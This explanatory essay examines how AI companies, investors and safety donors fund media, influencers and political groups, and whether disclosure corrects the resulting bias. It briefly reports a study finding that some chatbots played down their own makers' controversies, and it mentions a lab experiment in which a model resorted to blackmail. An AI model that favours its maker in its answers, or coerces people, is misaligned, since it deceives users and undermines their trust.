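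This is a bias in topic and selection, with few signs of direct orders from funders. However, foundations and journalists both lose credibility if they admit to interference, so they may understate it in interviews. Scott and colleagues didn't compare the outlets' articles with those of similar outlets that had no foundation money. Lincoln (2025) reviewed work on journalism philanthropy and found that scholarly research was still limited. The evidence that foundation money causes bias is weaker than the evidence that drug company money does, partly because fewer people have looked for it.

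### Technology companies and AI

Research on social media is a closer parallel to AI, because the companies that fund some of the research also control the data. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. In 49 per cent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20 per cent of the articles revealed a tie to readers. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such ties.

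Only 21 per cent of the authors had any tie to the companies, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of funding and collaboration. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit companies that prefer to discuss their users' behaviour rather than their products, but it may also reflect which studies need a platform's help.

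Bak-Coleman and colleagues defined a tie broadly. A joint paper with a Microsoft researcher a few years earlier would count, even if the new article was about Facebook. They also missed many payments, because public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the journals' academic editors. The study doesn't test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the industry.

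Many AI researchers also depend on industry for data and computing power. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that papers funded by large technology companies were cited more than others and were more insular in what they cited. Better equipment could explain some of the extra citations. Whatever the cause, the companies' choice of topics will influence what other scientists work on.

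Some of these researchers also advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticised an article by 17 scholars on evidence-based AI policy because it didn't disclose five authors' ties to companies, including Meta and World Labs, which a16z has invested in. An official reading the article would have wanted to know about those ties, though the omission doesn't make the scholars' advice wrong.

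News about AI can favour the companies even when they haven't paid for it, for example when reporters rely only on industry sources. A 2018 study of British coverage, which the Reuters Institute described in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers were mostly cautious about AI, but more positive when the only people discussing a tool were those who made or sold it.

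AI companies now give news organisations money. In July 2026 OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI also helps fund a programme for large city newspapers, including The Philadelphia Inquirer, and has a deal with Axios itself. Other publishers license their articles to AI companies. No published study seems to test whether such deals change coverage of the companies that pay.

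Research on technology companies' earlier funding of journalism is mixed. News executives told researchers for Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* that the money had arrived sporadically and with conditions. But *Funding intermediaries*, a study of Google's and Facebook's grants to journalism, concluded that funding didn't guarantee favourable coverage.

AI companies also have a newer way to influence what people read about them: their chatbots' answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably different companies' AI systems treated news stories about their own makers and about other companies. Some systems played down their own makers' controversies. Comparing each system's treatment of several companies is a good way to distinguish favouritism from general politeness. AISST, a student AI safety group that has its own point of view, funded the research. The result doesn't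 show that any company intended the bias.

The direction of the bias in medicine and car advertising probably carries over to media about AI, since the incentives are similar, but the size doesn't. The bias could be larger in media about AI because a podcast host predicting the effects of AI has much more freedom to choose a conclusion than a researcher reporting the measured result of a drug trial. But a listener knows that a16z's podcast belongs to a16z, while a doctor may not notice who paid for a trial.

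### Does disclosure help?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. Students guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Other students acted as advisers, examining the jar closely and suggesting a value. The guessers were always paid more for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high, and only some of their guessers knew about this incentive.

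Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results for 147 students and six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned money for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

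Disclosure made the advice $4 worse. The guessers did discount it, but not by enough, and their guesses became less accurate. (The last group's average guess was almost exactly right only because very high and very low guesses cancelled out.)

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons the advisers exaggerated more. Some expected guessers to discount the advice and raised it to compensate. Others may have felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. In a later experiment, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

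The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore repeated it with 261 people, using the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Guessers again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

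Vague warnings, like a16z's notice that it "may" have investments in the companies discussed, probably do little. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was far too high or too low. Some were told that whoever suggested it "may have been trying" to influence them, and others were told in which direction. Neither warning noticeably reduced the figure's effect on their estimates.

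Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers gained if someone chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended that lottery without revealing their interest, 52 per cent of people complied. Compliance rose to 81 per cent when advisers revealed their interest, apparently because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people decided in private. Podcast listeners and television viewers usually decide in private, so this problem shouldn't affect them much.

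People discounted biased advice when they received unbiased advice at the same time and knew which was which. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

The evidence that disclosure matters is stronger for political advertising. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, a 2015 article, the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler reported an experiment in which attack advertisements were more effective when they came from an unknown group than from the opposing candidate. Telling viewers about the group's donors removed that advantage. This suggests that groups such as Build American AI benefit from keeping their donors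 private.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Ridout and his colleagues changed what viewers knew about the sponsor without giving the sponsor a chance to respond, whereas Cain's advisers could respond and gave worse advice. Political groups can also respond, for instance by making harsher advertisements or giving a new committee a pleasant name.

### How much should a funded opinion change a reader's mind?

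Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the risk from AI is exaggerated, and then hears an industry-funded programme say that it is. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely the programme was to say so if the risk were not exaggerated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme would call the risk exaggerated with probability 0.98 if it is exaggerated and 0.95 if it is not. Over 100 cases of each kind, she would hear the claim 193 times, and it would be true in 98 of them. Hearing it should therefore raise her belief from 50 per cent to about 51.

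Now suppose she hears the same claim from a source that would make it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. She would hear it 70 times when it is true and 30 times when it is false, so her belief should rise to 70 per cent. This source is wrong quite often, but its opinion is much more informative because it depends on the facts.

The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.03 for the programme and 2.33 for the other source. It would take about 27 such programmes, with independently formed opinions, to justify the same change of mind as the other source. Programmes that share a funder or repeat one another's arguments are not independent, so even 27 of them might add little to what she learned from one.

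The same programme would be very informative if it denied that the risk is exaggerated. It would do so in only 2 of the 100 cases where the risk is exaggerated, and in 5 of the 100 where it isn't. Hearing the denial should lower her belief that the risk is exaggerated to 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent. A funded speaker who disagrees with the funder therefore deserves close attention.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a listener can estimate them from a programme's record. If the programme has never aired anything its funder would dislike, in good years or bad, she will learn almost nothing from its next favourable opinion.

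It makes little difference whether the programme's opinion results from pressure or selection. Suppose that 60 of 100 commentators would think the risk exaggerated if it were, and only 20 would think so if it weren't. A funder looking for a commentator with that opinion could find one in either case. The host may be sincere and may have formed the opinion years before the money arrived, but the listener learns only that at least one person holds it. She would learn much more from a survey showing whether the number was 20 or 60.

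This reasoning applies to opinions that a listener has to take on trust. If a host says that a state law would cost a ten-person firm $200,000 a year, the listener can read the law and ask how the host calculated the figure. A lobbyist's funding doesn't make a sound calculation wrong. However, a funder can choose which true facts to mention, and checking those facts won't reveal what the programme left out. To find that, the listener needs to hear from someone with a different funder or none.

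## Does the charge of funded bias apply equally to both sides?

People who want to hear about AI from sources that don't own shares in AI companies can turn to the videos, newsletters and reporters that AI safety donors support. The industry's defenders reply that donors have bought this coverage too. Some of their charges are accurate, but several would also apply to the defenders themselves.

### The charge against safety media

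Marc Andreessen based his version on an idea from economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because a ban removed their legal competitors. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of Andreessen's terms, the "Baptists" of AI spread moral panic and the "Bootleggers" earn money from regulation. In his essay, published by a16z, he argues that the Bootleggers usually win, getting protection from competition while the sincere reformers provide cover.

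He then widens the definition, saying that anyone who takes a salary or grant from a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger".

The narrow version describes a real danger, because a company can hide behind people who sincerely want a rule that would also help the company. The wide version is too broad. If being paid to express an opinion makes someone a Bootlegger, so is everyone who works on a16z's podcasts. A bootlegger profits from the ban, whereas a researcher earns a salary for studying the problem, as a doctor does for warning about smoking. Opponents of regulation also include Baptists, who distrust the state on principle, and Bootleggers, who would save money without the rules, and Andreessen may well be both.

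The founders of the super PAC Leading the Future described their opponents as "a vast force out there" that wanted to slow AI down and presented the PAC as the counterforce, SiliconANGLE reported when the PAC launched. David Sacks was more specific, writing on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

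Sacks's charge about the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a month later, concerned public opinion. According to Roytburg, he cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways that could also help explain the gap, including press freedom.

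Americans' fears about AI don't closely match the donors' fears either. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked the danger that AI could destroy humanity lowest among its possible concerns. If donors had created the public's distrust of AI, the fear they paid to spread should have ranked higher.

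Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

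The money for work on existential risk does come from a small circle of donors, but Leading the Future also got nearly all its disclosed money from four people. Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion covers studying existential risk as well as publicising it, so it doesn't measure media spending alone. Moskovitz's foundation has even paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Groups can also share a donor without coordinating what they say.

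In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) applied her argument to *The AI Doc*, a film that presents Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology, as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. She pointed out that his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI. The grant was partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. Audiences know that Sam Altman has an interest in OpenAI's success, but few would guess that Harris's organisation had taken this money, so the film-makers should have mentioned it.

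Her reporting also includes a case that doesn't fit the theory. Stop AI, whose members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, has no rich donors. One of its founders had driven for a food delivery company and lived in a homeless shelter for four months. He was more frightened of AI than almost anyone with a grant, so money can't be the only source of the fear.

### Profit and conviction

Other critics think the industry's money is different in kind. Sledge reported that Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, calls super PACs modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake "corporate supremacist". An investor in AI makes money if the public accepts the investor's argument and lawmakers drop a costly rule, whereas a donor who gives $1 million to warn about AI does not get that money back even if the warning persuades people.

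That difference is important, but donors and the people they support have other stakes. A donor who has spent ten years and a fortune trying to prevent a catastrophe would find it painful to conclude that none was coming. Grantees have salaries, reputations and friends in the movement. In one respect, safety groups depend more on their conclusion than the investors do. An organisation founded to prevent AI from causing human extinction might have to close if its staff decided the danger was imaginary, whereas a16z could change its mind about a state law and carry on investing.

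Some donors also have money at stake. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Regulation could reduce the value of such an investment if it slowed every laboratory, or increase it if it burdened Anthropic's rivals more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates weren't raising the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risked being "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

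Investors may believe the pro-AI messages they fund. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. People invest in technologies they expect to succeed, so the belief often comes before the financial interest. Andreessen's investments in AI are evidence that he is sincere, as Moskovitz's donations are for him. Either could still be wrong, and both would find it expensive or embarrassing to change their minds.

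The financial interest is still easier to detect and more closely tied to particular decisions. A lawmaker's vote can raise the value of an investor's stake overnight, and an accountant can estimate by how much. Nobody can quantify a donor's attachment to an idea, and no law requires donors to disclose it.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The story's author was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which paid the author's salary. In late 2025, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell received some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

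OpenAI was right that the story should have disclosed its funding from the start. But Semafor reported that the company objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting. Who paid the reporter had no bearing on whether OpenAI had made the threats. The link to the institute was a good reason to check the story, which anyone could do by reading the legal papers or asking the nonprofits.

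The same rule applies to the industry's claims. Andreessen says AI laws will crush small companies, and a reader can test that claim without knowing what he owns shares in. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to developers of the most powerful models, so a ten-person firm that builds an app on someone else's model would not have to publish a safety plan. He would be wrong about that law but could be right about one that also covered small firms.

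Weiss-Blatt's best criticism of *The AI Doc* also has nothing to do with funding, and it would be just as good if a16z had paid her to make it. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a safety research group, says that the model in Anthropic's blackmail experiment learned to blackmail on its own. Weiss-Blatt replied that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result.

An argument is not wrong because of who funded it. Andreessen funds AI optimists and Moskovitz funds pessimists, so that test would reject both groups, even though one must be closer to the truth than the other. Funding matters most when an audience has to take an opinion on trust.

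### What safety donors pay for

Safety donors pay for finished videos, for reporters and for influencers' time. In February 2024 Moskovitz's philanthropy, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of about $1.5 million over two years to Rational Animations, which makes cartoons for YouTube. The grant was for videos about AI risk and related subjects, and was part of an effort to enlarge the community of people who work on global catastrophes, according to *Rational Animations* (2024), a page on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give. The funder, sum and purpose are public, but few people watching a cartoon would think to look them up.

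AI in Context is a YouTube channel that belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. Its first long video, in 2025, dramatised a forecast in which people lose control of AI within a few years. The video cost about $160,000, including staff time, and had 8.9 million views by the end of the year. *Our donors* lists everyone who has given 80,000 Hours more than £25,000. The nonprofit had received about £45 million for all its work by January 2026, and Coefficient Giving was its largest donor.

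Transformer also gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon transform society and could pose serious risks. According to the policy, funders have no say in which stories Transformer covers and don't review them. Transformer takes no advertising, forbids its staff to own shares in companies they cover, and promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. Reporters may not cover an AI company that employs their spouse.

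The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, set a goal of supporting 10,000 stories about AI at major outlets by 2030. It stated the goal on Manifund, a site where projects raise money. Its fellowships grew from seven reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Examiner also reported that the Future of Life Institute and another safety funder had each given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million.

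The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that might encourage self-harm and data centres' energy use. Most AI reporters cover these subjects, so the list is weak evidence of a donor's influence. To show influence, the Examiner would have needed to compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. It acknowledged that some fellows wrote favourable stories, and that Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI rather than their ideology.

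Even if every fellow reports fairly, the funding increases the number of reporters covering AI. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs, so donors let it cover AI in more depth while it cut staff elsewhere. Max Tani, who wrote Semafor's article, thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some critical of Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Tani asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations and declined to comment.

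Safety groups pay influencers as well. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel's videos in 2025 and early 2026, but one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a science programme run by the YouTube star Hank Green. The Frame Fellowship required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society for eight weeks.

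The 60 per cent rule directly controls topics, but not conclusions. One fellow mostly makes videos about work and jobs. Green has said he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, and he has done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. ControlAI and the institute discussed their payments with a reporter. By contrast, Build American AI's influencer campaign became public because its agencies approached a journalist.

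If Sabine Hossenfelder's account is accurate, the secret offer she described would be just as bad if the unnamed client was a safety group.

Influencers also have a reason to exaggerate that has nothing to do with donors. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, posted one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that attracted little attention at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

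### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First Action, founded by two former members of Congress, is the safety side's closest equivalent to Leading the Future's network. By 30 June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Co-founder Brad Carson said that no official who supported AI safeguards would "stand alone".

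Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift of $20 million in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. News organisations, including Transformer, assumed the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer later asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with a law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. The company revealed only then that it had barred the recipient from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

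Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First. Politicians and other donors could believe that Anthropic would match Leading the Future's spending, and neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected them. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it immediately said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The second gift took Public First's total past $100 million, of which Anthropic had supplied at most about 40 per cent.

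The restriction separates Anthropic from elections less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) normally has to keep election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without breaking that limit. The two kinds of spending are also hard to tell apart. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It didn't tell them how to vote, so it could count as education. Leading the Future had also endorsed Gottheimer.

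Most of the other donors are anonymous. Transformer calculated from election filings that, by the spring, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors other than Anthropic to its super PACs. Six people had given to the super PACs directly and so had to be named, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley AI researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 to counter the industry's spending. He told Transformer that keeping other donors anonymous in this way "seems pretty standard".

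Keeping donors' names private is standard, but Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its most important policy issue. It is referring to AI companies' openness about dangerous models, not to campaign finance, but a voter could reasonably expect the group to be open about its own money.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. The super PAC can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic's employees can also contribute to AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to candidates in both parties. Each employee can give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

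Amodei's gift was personal, like Greg Brockman's to Leading the Future, though Brockman and his wife gave 25 times as much. But OpenAI says it has given nothing to political groups of this kind, while Anthropic has given $40 million of company money to one.

Anthropic denies that the policies it supports are for its own benefit and says they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Some of them clearly could hurt it, since it wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models and it makes some of the most powerful ones. Its transparency proposals would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which weakens the accusation that it wants to burden startups.

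Anthropic also supports policies that would help its business by holding back competitors. It favors tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and measures against distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a more expensive model's answers. There are good security arguments for these policies, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want them.

Transformer questioned the group's claim to be fighting "Big Tech". Voters who heard that phrase would be unlikely to guess that one of the country's most valuable AI companies had helped pay for the campaign. The description is misleading in much the same way as Build American AI's use of the word "grassroots".

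### Six cases compared

The table applies the same questions to three industry-funded operations and three that safety donors support.

| Case | Who gains if the audience agrees? | Who controls the content? | What can the audience find out? | Scale | Room for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z's podcast | The firm, through its stakes in AI companies | The firm | The owner is obvious, but the size of each stake isn't public | 1 million downloads a month | The firm chooses the guests; some critics appear on its channels |
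| TBPN | OpenAI | The hosts, under an unpublished agreement | OpenAI's ownership is public, but the hosts don't always mention it | About 70,000 viewers per episode before the sale | Reports bad news about OpenAI |
| Build American AI | AI companies and investors | The group and its agencies | Most donors are private, and some paid posts didn't make the sponsor clear | About $50 million in cash in August 2026 | None expected |
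| AI in Context | No investor directly; 80,000 Hours advances its cause | 80,000 Hours | The owner names its large donors | 8.9 million views for its first long video | The owner chooses the stories |
| Transformer | No direct profit, though its main funder's founder invested in Anthropic | Its editors, under published rules | It names its main funder and promises disclosure in relevant stories | At least four journalists | Criticises groups on its own side |
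| Public First Action | Possibly Anthropic; most other donors are unknown | The group | Anthropic's gifts are public, but most other donors are private | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 | None expected |

The available figures can't show which side's campaign is larger, because downloads, views and dollars have no common unit, and cash in the bank isn't the same as money raised. The political networks' fundraising claims are easier to compare. Leading the Future, the industry's network, claimed to have raised more than $140 million by spring 2026, and Public First Action claimed more than $80 million by the end of June. By those claims, the industry's network was ahead, but by less than two to one. *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC analysis reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also put the two networks' combined total above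 $200 million.

The charge of funded bias applies most equally to Build American AI and Public First Action. Both exist to persuade, so neither should be expected to present its opponents' views fairly. Both keep most of their donors private and describe themselves in ways that hide how much they depend on rich companies or people. Public First Action has the worse record on anonymous money in elections, while Build American AI has the worse record on hidden endorsements, since no comparable evidence exists against Public First Action.

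The podcast and AI in Context are also alike in that each owner decides what its audience hears. Some viewers found the first AI in Context video alarmist and speculative, just as critics find a16z's programmes too optimistic. But a16z could make millions of dollars from a favourable change in the law, and the people who choose its guests may share the profit. 80,000 Hours would gain influence, donations and job security for its staff, but it has no stake in a company that would gain value if the law changed as its videos recommended.

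TBPN and Transformer are harder to compare because TBPN is a talk show and Transformer employs investigative reporters. Transformer has stronger formal protections. Its rules are public, and Coefficient Giving funds it but doesn't employ its reporters. TBPN's hosts work for the company they cover and help with its marketing. But both publications depend heavily on one source of money, and a promise not to interfere doesn't protect either of them if the funder stops paying.

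The outlets' conduct is better evidence of their independence than their rules are. In separate articles, Transformer has criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors and called it a possible "paper tiger" after learning of the limits on Anthropic's gift. Neither article can have pleased people who share the aims of Transformer's funders. TBPN has criticised its owner, OpenAI, which is a harder test than criticising an ally, though its hosts spent little time on OpenAI's responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. A comparable test for Transformer would be investigating Coefficient Giving.

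Funders on both sides choose people and outlets that share their views. Coefficient Giving supports people who already take AI risk seriously, and Transformer tells its readers that it takes the risk seriously. Andreessen Horowitz looks for podcasts that share its editorial vision. Anyone who dismisses Transformer on those grounds should also dismiss Andreessen Horowitz's shows. It would be fairer to treat both as knowledgeable sources with predictable views.

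### When the companies issue the warnings

Some critics think it is a mistake to put the industry on one side and the warnings on the other. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves by talking constantly about future risks. If that is right, videos about extinction paid for by AI safety funders may help the companies they are meant to restrain.

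Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the two opposing camps had polarised the debate at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Neither camp's donors have much reason to fund media about those effects.

Andreessen also distrusts warnings from people who build AI. In his essay, he quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. But this theory doesn't easily explain why the industry's donors have spent tens of millions of dollars fighting the rules that such warnings encourage.

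In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people learned through his post that leading researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction, sometimes at 10 or 20 per cent. Some people suspected an organised campaign. Obsolete replied that no such campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day, or the AI industry would have a better image.

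Anthropic and OpenAI would ordinarily gain from moving fast, so their leaders' support that month for pacing the most advanced AI is more informative than another investor's call to speed up. That support also puts OpenAI's chief executive at odds with Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund. Public First Action fits the definitions of both industry-funded and safety-funded media, because an AI company pays for much of its campaign for regulation.

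A company can also gain from a slowdown, since the leader may keep its lead if everyone has to wait. The details of each proposal matter more than who pays to promote it. A limit that stops the most advanced laboratory first would hurt that laboratory. But if existing companies received a licence automatically and newcomers had to apply, the rule would protect existing companies from competition, which is what Andreessen's Bootleggers want.
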